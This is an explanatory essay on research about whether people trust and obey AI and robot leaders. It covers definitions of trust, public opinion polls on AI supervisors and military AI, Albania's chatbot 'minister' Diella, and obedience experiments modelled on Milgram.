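# Trust in machine leaders: would people take orders and life-and-death decisions from an autonomous system?

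## Trust, reliance and obedience: what the terms mean

A machine leader is an autonomous system that directs people's actions, whether as a supervisor at work, a commander in the field or an official who rules on claims. Research on whether people accept such direction is new, and most of its terms come from the older fields of organisational psychology, which studies why employees trust managers and colleagues, and human factors engineering, which studies how pilots, plant operators and drivers use automatic equipment. Neither field was created to study machines that give orders, but their terms are still useful if we distinguish between the several things people commonly call "trust".

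Suppose the driver of a supply truck comes to a fork and is told to take the north road. If the instruction comes from a navigation app, she can ignore it and nobody will ask why. If it comes from a robot teammate steering the truck ahead of hers, going south splits the convoy and the shared job suffers. If it comes from an AI supervisor that her employer uses to set routes and log every deviation, she may lose a bonus or her job if she refuses. If she is a soldier and it comes from an AI commander in a war, refusing is an offence, and one of the two roads is under fire, but she does not know which.

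In all four cases she turns north, and an observer would see no difference, but the turn can mean different things. She relies on the machine if she acts on its output, whatever she feels about it. She complies if she does what she is instructed to do, for whatever reason, including fear of losing her bonus. A driver can rely on a speedometer but can't comply with it, because it gives no instructions. She obeys only if she does as she is told because of who or what gives the order, so a driver who was going north anyway has complied without obeying. Trust is a state of mind that may or may not lie behind any of these actions. Legitimacy concerns whether the machine, or whoever put it in charge, has a right to direct her.

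### Two definitions of trust

Most later work starts from a definition of trust written for workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, regardless of whether the first can monitor or control the other. A person therefore needs trust only when they have something to lose. Trust is the willingness to take that risk, which is separate from taking it. Predictability is not enough for trust. For example, a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any. Mayer and colleagues limited the definition to trust in a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, which, read strictly, excludes most machines.

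In 2004 *Trust in automation*, by the engineering researchers Lee and See, extended trust to machines by defining it as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach his or her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See deliberately changed "willingness" to "attitude". They worked with a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, and one can occur without the other. An operator who trusts a system may not use it because she has no time to switch it on, the effort outweighs the benefit, or she is confident that she can do the job better herself. A driver who distrusts her navigation app may follow it anyway because she has no map.

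Together, the two definitions make trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another's decisions in the expectation that they will serve one's aims. A driver can easily expect this of a navigation app because she chose the destination. It is harder to expect of an AI commander, because it pursues the army's aims, and an order that serves them well may get her killed. She can still trust it in the full sense if she has made the army's aims her own and believes it will not sacrifice her life carelessly, but this requires much more belief than trusting that the app has accurate maps.

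People can also cooperate with a party they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. They added that controls or a lack of alternatives can also produce cooperation without trust. In their workplace cases, the person who cooperates faces little or no risk. But if the soldier at the fork obeys a machine she distrusts, she is still exposed to its mistakes, though unwillingly.

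In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out that delegation and organisational rules can give authority to a machine's output, even when the system has no human-like understanding of its role. They also distinguish perceived status from formal authority. For example, calling dispatching software a "manager" may raise its standing with drivers, but its routes are binding because of the employer's rules.

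### Ability, integrity and benevolence in a machine

According to Mayer and colleagues, whether someone trusts another party depends on their general readiness to trust and on how they perceive that party's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to send to a customer. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good for reasons other than profit, as a mentor might wish a protégé well.

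Lee and See matched each of these to something an operator can learn about a machine. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the system does, how reliably it does it, and its record. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation and make sense to the person using it. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built the system and whether people now use it as intended. For the driver, performance is the share of past routes that turned out to be open, process is whether the software weighs road reports in a way she would accept, and purpose is whether it exists to bring trucks home or only to move cargo forward.

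Trust in machines least resembles trust in people on loyalty and shared values, which matter most for command. Both are central to trust between people, but automation has no intentions of its own and so cannot be loyal. Lee and See answered that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may in any case attribute motives to a machine that talks (perceived mind is the extent to which people believe a machine can think and feel). *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of research methods, also treats integrity and benevolence as harder to apply to machines than ability, because people may not see some machines as having either quality. Questionnaire designers have had the same difficulty. The Trust in AI Scale, as *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) describes it, combines benevolence and integrity into "human-like trust" and measures competence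 separately as "functionality trust".

An AI supervisor or commander embodies the intentions of its designer and also those of the employer or general staff, who choose its goals and can change them overnight. A subordinate who asks whether the machine means well is asking about the intentions of these people, whom she may never have met.

### Who decides, who can override, who answers

The truck driver's cases cover a range of roles, which differ in who or what makes the decision. A navigation app is a tool if it only displays a map and an adviser if it recommends a road. As an adviser, it is a simple decision-support system, which is software that recommends an action for a person to accept or reject. The table describes each role in its pure form.

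| Role of the machine | Who decides | Who can override | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The person using it | The user, at any moment | The user, or the maker if the tool was faulty |
| Adviser | The person, after hearing a recommendation | The person, by rejecting it | The person who accepted or rejected it |
| Teammate | Person and machine, each for its own share of the task | The person, for her own share; a human team leader for the whole | The human members and whoever assigned the machine to the team |
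| Supervisor | The machine, within limits that an employer sets | A human manager; the worker can only appeal or refuse | The employer, at least formally |
| Commander | The machine, including on risks to life | A human superior, if one is watching and has time; the subordinate can only disobey | Disputed: the superior, the subordinate who acted, or those who built and fielded the system |

Tool, adviser and teammate are roles in the cooperation relationship, in which the machine helps or works beside a person who keeps the right to decide. Supervisor and commander are roles in the command relationship, in which the machine decides and the person is expected to carry out the decision. The distinction is less clear in practice than in the table, because a person can formally keep the right to decide without having a real choice. A recommendation that arrives three seconds before impact leaves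 no time to consider it, and a clerk who must justify in writing every rejection of the software's advice may soon stop rejecting it.

Most of the theory was developed for the upper rows of the table. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, treat autonomy as something a user delegates to a machine while still supervising it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and describe a person who receives advice, stays in control and takes responsibility for the final choice. A machine leader reverses these roles. Results about machine advisers may well apply to machine commanders, but researchers have to show that they do.

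### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even though it is at least as good as the alternative. Yasseri and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for people who discount a system's advice after seeing it make a few mistakes. Calibrated trust, which avoids both errors, rises and falls with the machine's reliability.

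In an invented example, a driver faces 100 forks in dry weather and 100 in snow, and only one of the two roads at each fork is open. On her own, she picks the open road 70 times out of 100 in either weather. The machine picks it 90 times out of 100 in dry weather, but only 50 in snow, which blinds its sensors and leaves it no better than chance.

| What the driver does | Right in dry weather | Right in snow | Total out of 200 |
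|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Always follows her own judgement | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Follows the machine only in dry weather | 90 | 70 | 160 |

The driver who always follows shows automation bias in the snow, and the one who never follows shows algorithm aversion in the dry. Each loses 20 correct turns and their totals are identical, so a researcher who looked only at final accuracy could not tell the two errors apart. The driver in the bottom row has calibrated trust. Lee and See also describe resolution, meaning how finely trust separates different levels of capability. If the machine becomes much less accurate in snow but the driver's confidence in it falls only slightly, her resolution is poor and she will probably keep following it.

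Researchers often report a switching rate, the share of decisions that people change after hearing advice. If the driver and the machine make mistakes independently, they disagree at 34 of the dry forks (27 where only the machine is right, 7 where only she is) and at 50 of the snowy ones (15 where only the machine is right, 35 where only she is). A driver who always follows the machine therefore switches more often in snow, when she should switch less, and 35 of her 50 switches there are for the worse. A high switching rate shows that a machine has influence, but not whether it deserves that influence.

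Researchers have no settled way to count the mistakes, either. In snow this driver follows 50 wrong instructions, but at 15 of those forks she would have gone wrong unaided. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use a method that would count all 50 as over-reliance. Ten others use a method that counts only cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed, which leaves 35. The narrower count seems to be a better measure of whether the machine changed her behaviour, though the wider one is closer to what matters to the people waiting for the truck.

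Both the switching rate and the narrower count need a decision made before the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. Commanders don't record a soldier's own judgment before giving an order, so studies of obedience have to measure other things, such as whether people carry out the instruction, how long they hesitate and at what point they refuse.

### Asking people, giving them scenarios and watching them

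Survey answers are the easiest evidence to collect. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) uses typical questions, such as "How much do you trust the AI system?" Such questions measure attitudes, though sometimes not quite the intended one. One questionnaire for trust in automation uses Mayer's wording almost unchanged, with an automated system in place of the other party. But in the checklist that accompanies HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), it fails the criterion that its final items capture the concept as its authors defined it. A single rating also misses how trust changes from minute to minute as the machine succeeds or fails.

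A hypothetical scenario gets closer to action. The respondent reads that an AI commander has ordered a retreat and says whether he would obey. His answer expresses an intention, and researchers can use the method to study situations that no laboratory could stage. But he risks nothing by disobeying an imaginary commander, and he has to guess how he would behave when frightened, rushed or surrounded by comrades who are already leaving.

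Measuring trust through behaviour gives participants something to lose, though often not much. In the same 2025 study, participants also played a trust game. Each began with 100 points, convertible into money, and could send any part of them to an AI. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the AI chose how much to give back. A participant who sent 40 points kept 60, and the AI received 120. The number of points sent measured trust. Outside games, Israelsen and Ahmed list behaviours such as accepting a machine's plan, demanding a new one, or switching the autonomy off and steering by hand. They regard behaviour as more objective evidence because people rate their own trust inconsistently, but they note that people can behave in much the same way while feeling quite different degrees of trust. Likewise, the observer at the roadside who sees a truck turn north cannot tell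 trust from fear of a court martial.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different steps between belief and behaviour, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that those steps can diverge. Time pressure, effort, penalties and the lack of an alternative all affect behaviour after the attitude has formed. Trust and reliance may also have different causes. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) proposes that judgements about knowledge shape trust, while the social ease of turning to a source shapes reliance. If so, a student could trust a professor more than a chatbot and still take every question to the chatbot. A high trust score also does not show good judgement. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues that assessing judgement requires knowing whether a person's trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether their action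 fits the risk of the task.

Researchers cannot close the gap between methods when the orders are lethal, because no experimenter can let a machine order a real killing. Studies of obedience to such orders therefore rely on surveys, scenarios and simulations in which the participants know, or could work out, that nobody will die. Accidents and wars involve real deaths but lack a comparison group, and the people involved had seldom said beforehand what they would do.

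## What people say they would accept

A good survey can ask a cross-section of a whole country about machine leaders, which laboratory studies rarely do. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), live interviewers surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March. They dialled random landline and mobile numbers, whereas many online polls draw on people who signed up to answer surveys. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points for the whole sample and wider for any group within it.

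### An AI boss and an AI clerk

Quinnipiac's interviewers asked people whether they would be willing to have a job in which their direct supervisor "was an AI program that assigned your tasks and set your schedule". Eighty percent were unwilling and 15 percent were willing. The share who were unwilling varied little between groups, at 78 percent of Republicans, 84 percent of Democrats, 88 percent of white-collar employees and 81 percent of blue-collar employees. Among Gen Z (here, adults born from 1997 to 2008), 82 percent were unwilling, although only 16 percent had never used AI tools. People from households with incomes under $50,000 were the most willing, at 20 percent, compared with 11 to 13 percent in richer households. Quinnipiac did not ask why, but people in poorer households may have less choice of employer or worse human bosses.

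The question combines a function, assigning tasks and shifts, with the title of supervisor. Rostering software can perform that function while a human keeps the title, and some of the 80 percent may work under such software without objecting. The wording also doesn't specify whether a person could overrule the program, hear an appeal against it or decide who gets fired. Respondents had to fill in those details, so some may have been refusing a program that could dismiss them, and others an automatic timetable.

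A year earlier, Quinnipiac University had asked about AI doing the work of officials. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it telephoned 1,562 adults in early April and asked whether they would be comfortable with an AI tool doing four jobs (margin of error 2.5 points). Only 23 percent were comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims, 27 percent with it screening loan applications and 30 percent with it screening job applications. But 53 percent were comfortable with AI helping the police identify suspects, for example by facial recognition.

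Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggested that people reject AI that influences personal outcomes and are more open to AI that seems to protect society. This is plausible, since most respondents can imagine applying for a loan and few expect to be a suspect. The wording may also have mattered, because the insurer's tool "screens" claims, which sounds like deciding them, while the police tool "assists" officers, who still make the decision. The poll cannot separate the two explanations, because the job that served society was also the only one Quinnipiac described as assistance.

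### Medical scans and the last word

In the 2026 poll, interviewers asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 percent said they would rely on the AI alone, while 14 percent would rely on a human alone and 81 percent wanted both.

The 14 percent come close to textbook algorithm aversion, but the 81 percent are harder to interpret. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took their wish for a human second opinion as a sign of how little people trust AI. But a second reader can be useful even when people trust the machine, depending on how disagreements are settled. Suppose that a program reads 95 of 100 scans correctly, a radiologist reads 90 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The pair gets 90 right if the radiologist's reading always prevails and 95 if the program's does, so neither rule improves on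 the program alone. The pair does better only if somebody can tell which reading is right when the two disagree. If somebody always could, the pair would fail only when both readings were wrong, on about one scan in 200.

Quinnipiac's respondents did not have to choose between these arrangements. Some of the 81 percent may have wanted a doctor who considers the machine's advice and then decides, which is a cooperation relationship. Others may have wanted a machine that decides while a doctor checks for obvious errors, which is close to a command relationship. The figure therefore shows that people want a human present, but not how much authority they would leave to the machine.

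### Weapons, and how wording moves the numbers

In a March 2026 poll that asked, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?", 51 percent of respondents were opposed and 36 percent in favour. Opinion was far more divided on this than on the AI boss. Democrats opposed it by 72 to 20, while Republicans supported it by 56 to 27. Gen Z opposed it by 69 to 24, while the Silent Generation, born from 1928 to 1945, supported it by 47 to 32. Birnbaum (2026) notes in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that the poll followed reports that the Pentagon had used AI from the company Anthropic in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Given the sharp party divide, some respondents were probably judging the administration and its wars as much as the technology.

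Most respondents also knew little about the subject. According to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov found that only 8 percent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran. The word "select" in the question is also ambiguous, because respondents could have pictured either a decision-support system or a machine that chooses and fires by itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in May that humans make the decisions and AI makes no lethal ones, which would make the military's targeting software a decision-support system.

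Other American polls show how much the answers depend on the question. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) commissioned the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which put two questions about lethal force to the same 2,200 adults. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) offered a middle option between building AI weapons and rejecting them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll that mentioned foreign rivals. An older online survey by the Brookings Institution, described in West's *Brookings survey finds divided views on artificial intelligence for warfare* (2018), also mentioned them.

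| Poll | Subject of the question | For AI | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, March 2026 | Whether lethal decisions need human judgement | 11% (say no) | 75% (say yes) |
| ARI, March 2026 | Whether AI weapons may ever decide alone to kill | 29% | 57% |
| ITIF, February 2026 | What to do about AI-controlled weapons | 21% would deploy them | 49% would research but not deploy them |
| Axios, September 2025 | Developing AI weapons | 39% | 48% |
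| West, August 2018 | Developing AI for warfare | 30% | 39% |
| West, August 2018 | The same, if adversaries already do so | 45% | 25% |

ARI asked two nearly identical questions, but 11 percent of respondents took the machine's side on the first and 29 percent did on the second. The first asked whether they agreed that such decisions "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". The second asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill. People tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, which favors the human side on the first question and the machine side on the second. The second is also a yes-or-no question with answers that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so some respondents may have chosen the opposite of what they meant. The totals imply that at least 90 or so of the 2,200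 respondents agreed with both. They didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because someone could have had the general rule in mind when reading "entirely" and an exception when reading "ever".

What rivals are doing matters about as much. In the Brookings survey, support rose by 15 points when respondents were asked to suppose that adversaries were already building such weapons, and Axios reported a shift in the same direction in the Gallup poll seven years later. All of these questions concern what a country should own, so a person's support for matching China's weapons doesn't show that they would serve under one of the machines.

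*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence from outside the United States. In January 2026 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group of three, the AI supported a human decision, acted with a human in the loop, or acted on its own. Support was lower for the lethal uses and fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force came last in all nine countries. That ranking deserves more weight than any single percentage in the table above, because the same people rated all six uses and the order held across very different countries.

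Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI in general does good, followed by hawkishness, meaning a readiness to use military force. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions helped explain views on fully autonomous killing but did little to explain views on the other uses. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI. They suggest that some respondents may see AI as dangerous but necessary for their own side, which would fit the effect of mentioning rivals. These associations come from a single point in time, so they do not establish that a good experience with a chatbot makes people more supportive of armed robots.

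The six cases that respondents rated covered machines that advise commanders and machines that fire, but not a machine that orders a person to fire. National samples are also weak evidence of how the soldiers and officers who would receive such an order see it.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made a "minister" of Diella, a chatbot that had helped citizens use a government website and appeared as a woman in traditional dress. According to reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report, he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and so free them of corruption. The appointment seemed to offer a real test of a machine in high office, because companies and officials would have had to accept its decisions on public money if Diella had done this.

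Diella seems to have made no real decisions so far. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), published a month after the appointment, found no evidence of any. It explained that the decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The avatar's first address to parliament said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Rama also retreated from his first promise. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Spanish newspaper El País, quotes him as saying that the government does not delegate final decisions to Diella.

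A year after Diella's appointment, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been drafted, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). By then the main opposition party had asked the Constitutional Court who would be accountable for any decision Diella made. The decree does not settle this, because being responsible for running a system does not clearly make someone liable for a particular contract.

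The public response that journalists recorded was largely sceptical. Social media users predicted that in Albania even Diella would be corrupt. Opposition lawmakers protested and walked out during its parliamentary debut, though they also disputed the election that had produced that parliament. Diella was meant to end corruption, but prosecutors later accused senior officials of the agency that built and runs it of rigging tenders for a criminal group. ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for the alleged fraud. According to Digi24, scepticism turned to indignation when the agency's director and her deputy were put under house arrest.

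None of this measures how many Albanians would accept an AI minister. Press quotations are not a sample, and almost any new minister would have met suspicion, since EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, notes that 75 percent of Albanians distrust political parties and 60 percent distrust parliament. Diella also has a title but directs nobody, unlike the rostering software that directs workers without one. The episode does show how quickly people turn their attention from a machine official to the people behind it. Rama argued that technology has no friends to favour, but the agency's managers may have had friends to favour.

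### What a refusal predicts

People use AI even when they say they distrust it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37 to 51 percent. The share who thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time went from 22 to 21 percent, a change well within sampling error. Part of the rise in use may come from a change in how the survey was conducted. In 2025, interviewers skipped the list of activities for anyone who had already said they never use AI tools. In 2026 they read it to everyone, and some self-described non-users may have remembered a use on hearing it.

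A breakdown from 2025 avoids that problem. Among people who used AI tools "very often", 55 percent still said they could trust the information only some of the time or hardly ever. They evidently used the tools despite low trust. That may even be sensible if they check the answers, as a chatbot's user is free to do. Someone working under an AI supervisor may not have that freedom, so the gap between trust and use does not prove that the 80 percent would submit to an AI boss after all.

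Quinnipiac's poll should be used cautiously to predict what people would do. Quinnipiac asked about having a job under an AI supervisor, which suggests a new job offer. An employer is at least as likely to bring the software into a job that people already hold, where refusing it means resigning. The question also didn't mention pay, other available jobs or rent. The answers are probably a better guide to which of two similar jobs people would choose than to how many would quit.

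The polls are a better guide to what people will demand of governments, because large majorities favored oversight of AI in response to three different questions from two pollsters. The polls on weapons are less consistent. In the March 2026 poll, 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. About 8 in 10 American adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

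Much of the distrust is aimed at the people who develop and use AI. In March 2026, 47 percent of Americans believed that the people leading AI development do not represent their interests, up from 37 percent a year before. In both years, 5 percent believed that they do. In September O'Neill said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. An employer might therefore win over some of the 80 percent by showing whose interests the program serves, without changing the program. The 15 percent who said yes might also change their minds if the program gave them a bad shift.

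## Obeying orders from robots and AI supervisors

Four in five Americans told Quinnipiac pollsters they would be unwilling to work under an AI supervisor, though probably few of them had tried it. For more than a decade, experimenters have put people under robots and programs that give orders and counted how many obey. Most have borrowed their method from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In the early 1960s, he had an experimenter order volunteers to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks. Whenever a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter replied with a fixed series of increasingly firm instructions to continue. More than half of the volunteers went on to the maximum of 450 volts, not knowing that the shocks were fake and the victim was an actor.

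### Eighty minutes of renaming files

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba used a boring task instead of a painful one. Participants changed file extensions from .jpg to .png in batches that grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000. Nobody told them in advance how many batches there were. They believed they were producing examples for a machine-learning system, but the researchers wanted to see what would happen when participants tried to stop.

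The experimenter, called Jim, sat at another desk. Half of the participants had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as Jim, and the other half had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice. Two of the researchers described the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* Participants heard twice, and read once, that they could leave once they felt they had provided enough data. But when someone tried to leave, Jim said, "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant insisted, Jim said that they hadn't collected enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and lastly that the experiment required it. Anyone who gave in went back to the files, and if they tried to quit again, Jim started over from the first and mildest prompt. The session ended early only if a participant still insisted after the last prompt.

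86 percent of participants kept going for the full 80 minutes under the human, compared with 46 percent under the robot. The researchers had expected people to follow the man and mostly ignore the robot, so the 46 percent surprised them more than the gap did. The groups were small, so neither figure is precise. It is also unclear how many people would have stayed with no experimenter in the room, since some people finish whatever they have agreed to do.

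A hidden operator in the next room partly controlled the robot, choosing its words and gestures, some prepared and some improvised, according to IEEE Spectrum, which quotes the paper at length. The researchers told participants that the robot needed "thinking time", which it signalled with a blinking light on its chest. Its replies were slower and less varied than the actor's, which may have weakened its authority, separately from any effect of its being a machine.

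Many of those who obeyed the robot argued with it first. They offered compromises, tried to reason with it and pointed out that they were free to go, then went back to renaming files. Some said afterwards that they thought the robot might have been broken. Employees who get a strange order from a human manager may think the manager foolish or malicious, but they don't usually suspect a malfunction. That suspicion gives people a respectable reason to disobey a machine, yet some of these participants stayed anyway, so they can hardly have been deferring to the robot's judgement. The researchers noticed that some people seemed to treat a person behind the robot as the real authority, which might explain why they kept obeying a robot they thought was faulty.

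### Other machines and other dull tasks

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in Poland with Pepper, another humanoid robot. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* reports that 63 percent obeyed the robot and 75 percent obeyed a human, a gap of 12 points, compared with 40 in Manitoba. The experiments used different robots in different countries and decades, and the Polish supervisor spoke up at subtler signs of reluctance, such as a pause of more than 10 seconds, so it is unclear what narrowed the gap.

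The Polish participants worked more slowly for the robot. SWPS University, where the group works, gives averages of 23 seconds per file and 355 files under the human, and 82 seconds per file and 224 files under the robot. The robot figures cannot both describe a typical participant, because 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. A few people who almost stopped working probably raised the average time, so the number of files, which was 37 percent lower under the robot, is the better guide. Counting who stayed to the end misses part of the resistance, because it treats people who stayed but dawdled as obedient.

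Changing the machine's body made no detectable difference to obedience. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared the human and the humanoid robot with two other machines. As before, 86 percent of participants obeyed the human and 46 percent obeyed the humanoid. A disc-shaped robot like a robotic vacuum cleaner was obeyed by 38 percent, and a box resembling a computer server, with lights and sounds, by 50 percent. With so few people per machine, the differences among the three machines could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that obedience depends on how much authority people believe a machine has. However, *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, from U of T Engineering News, reports that giving a robot a higher rank can make it less persuasive.

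In one pair of experiments, military cadets persisted longer than civilians for a human coach but hardly longer, if at all, for a robot. The coaches urged people to keep practising a difficult task, finding hostile targets in blurry radar images, after they first wanted to stop. Civilians continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 with a robot, while cadets continued for 27.6 minutes with a human and about 8 to 11 with robots. None of the coaches had military rank, however, and an order through the chain of command might have worked better than encouragement.

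### Embarrassing orders and electric shocks

People obey a robot almost as often as a human when the orders are quick and unpleasant rather than long and dull. Isabelle Menne had a Nao robot or a human order people to do eight odd or shameful things, such as tearing a page out of a book or picking their nose. *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?* (Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019) reports that 76 percent carried out all eight for the robot and 77 percent for the human. They reacted more slowly to the robot, though, much as people dawdled under Pepper.

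Schneeberger and colleagues then tried an animated character on a screen. They told 60 women, mostly first-year psychology students, that they were evaluating a test of creativity. Each woman sat alone in a room and took instructions by video from either the character or a human woman. The 18 tasks began harmlessly, with finding rhymes for "tree", and went on to dancing the chicken dance, galloping across the room like a horse, throwing a coffee cup on the floor and saying something really insulting. The last task was to pocket a pen discreetly on the way out. About 45 percent of the women completed all 18 tasks. There was no detectable difference between the two instructors, and the women reported similar stress and shame with both. Putting the human on a screen too removed an advantage that the actor in the Manitoba study had, because he was in the room and a refusal could have offended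 him in person.

Three members of the Polish group, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, returned to Milgram's own design in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023). They asked 40 people to give electric shocks to someone in the next room, 20 on a professor's instructions and 20 on a robot's. They screened out volunteers who might know of Milgram's work. Researchers may now repeat the experiment only up to a supposed 150 volts, or ten buttons, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. In each group, 18 of the 20 pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the robot stopped at the eighth button, and the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and the ninth.

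This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an order to hurt someone, but the evidence is limited. If 18 people out of 20 obey, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent, so the robot could have had much less authority than the professor, or more. Milgram's design also never asked anyone to kill, then or now. The volunteers believed that the shocks hurt, but they were in a supervised study of learning and could assume that the organisers would not let the learner die. A machine ordering a soldier to fire is too different a situation for us to infer anything from the 90 percent figure about how many would obey.

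It isn't clear why people obey humans more than machines on dull tasks but not on embarrassing or painful ones. Time may be part of the answer. Imitating a monkey takes seconds, whereas 80 minutes of renaming files gives a person time to wonder why she is taking orders from a robot. Another possibility is that machines have less authority but people find it easier to look ridiculous in front of them. However, Schneeberger and colleagues' participants reported as much shame under the animated character as under the human. It is also possible that people obey machines less on embarrassing and painful tasks too, but the groups tested were too small to show it.

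### Orders to treat someone unfairly

Unlike an order to rename files, which burdens the person who obeys it, the orders managers give often burden someone else. Four online experiments with 1,701 participants tested whether people are more willing to carry out an unfair order of this kind from a human or from an AI.

In the first study, participants imagined being a human resources officer at a company that needed to cut salaries by up to $5,000 per employee. They read about Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant who earned $38,500 a year and was the single parent of a two-year-old, and proposed a cut. Their supervisor then told them that single parents are likely to be absent more often, and that Jamie's salary should therefore fall by $4,151. The supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior specialist, or CompNet, an AI program. An organisational chart showed the supervisor above the participant.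 Participants also read that the supervisor decided their evaluations, promotions and raises. They then gave their final figure for the cut.

The researchers measured adherence as the share of the distance that a participant moved towards the instruction:

$$\text{adherence} = \frac{\text{final choice} - \text{first choice}}{\text{instruction} - \text{first choice}}$$

A score of 0 means the participant ignored the supervisor, and 1 means the participant adopted the supervisor's figure exactly. Unlike the switching rate, this score measures how far people changed their decisions. Participants averaged 0.31 under the human and 0.24 under the AI, so they moved less than a third of the way toward either supervisor's figure. At those averages, someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would have raised it by $977 for the human and $756 for the AI.

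The difference was small. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.24. Assuming scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant under the human would have adhered more than one from the other group about 57% of the time. The main comparisons in the later experiments gave values of d between 0.29 and 0.44.

In the fourth experiment, 320 participants made decisions about what they believed was real money. Each met a partner briefly in an online chat, then read a profile that supposedly belonged to that partner, an unemployed single parent of a small child, and recommended a bonus of up to a dollar for the partner's performance on a concentration task. The supervisor replied that single parents of young children are often tired, and suggested 8 cents. Adherence averaged 0.40 under the human supervisor and 0.29 under the AI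 (d = 0.29). The setting was more realistic, but it made participants' motives harder to interpret. They could earn up to 20 cents if their recommendation matched the partner's actual performance, so some may have lowered the bonus because they thought the supervisor's forecast was good, not because they were obeying an unfair order. The researchers paid everyone the same, so nobody lost money.

The researchers also estimated how differently each person in the first experiment would have reacted to the other supervisor. They predicted that 90 percent would have adhered less to the AI than to the human. The difference was greatest among people who said they generally follow their superiors without dissent, and it was larger among older and more experienced employees. The habit of obeying human bosses evidently does not fully carry over to a machine, and neither did the cadets' readiness to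 work for a human coach. Oddly, people who expected AI to be beneficial also showed a larger gap than those who had reservations about it.

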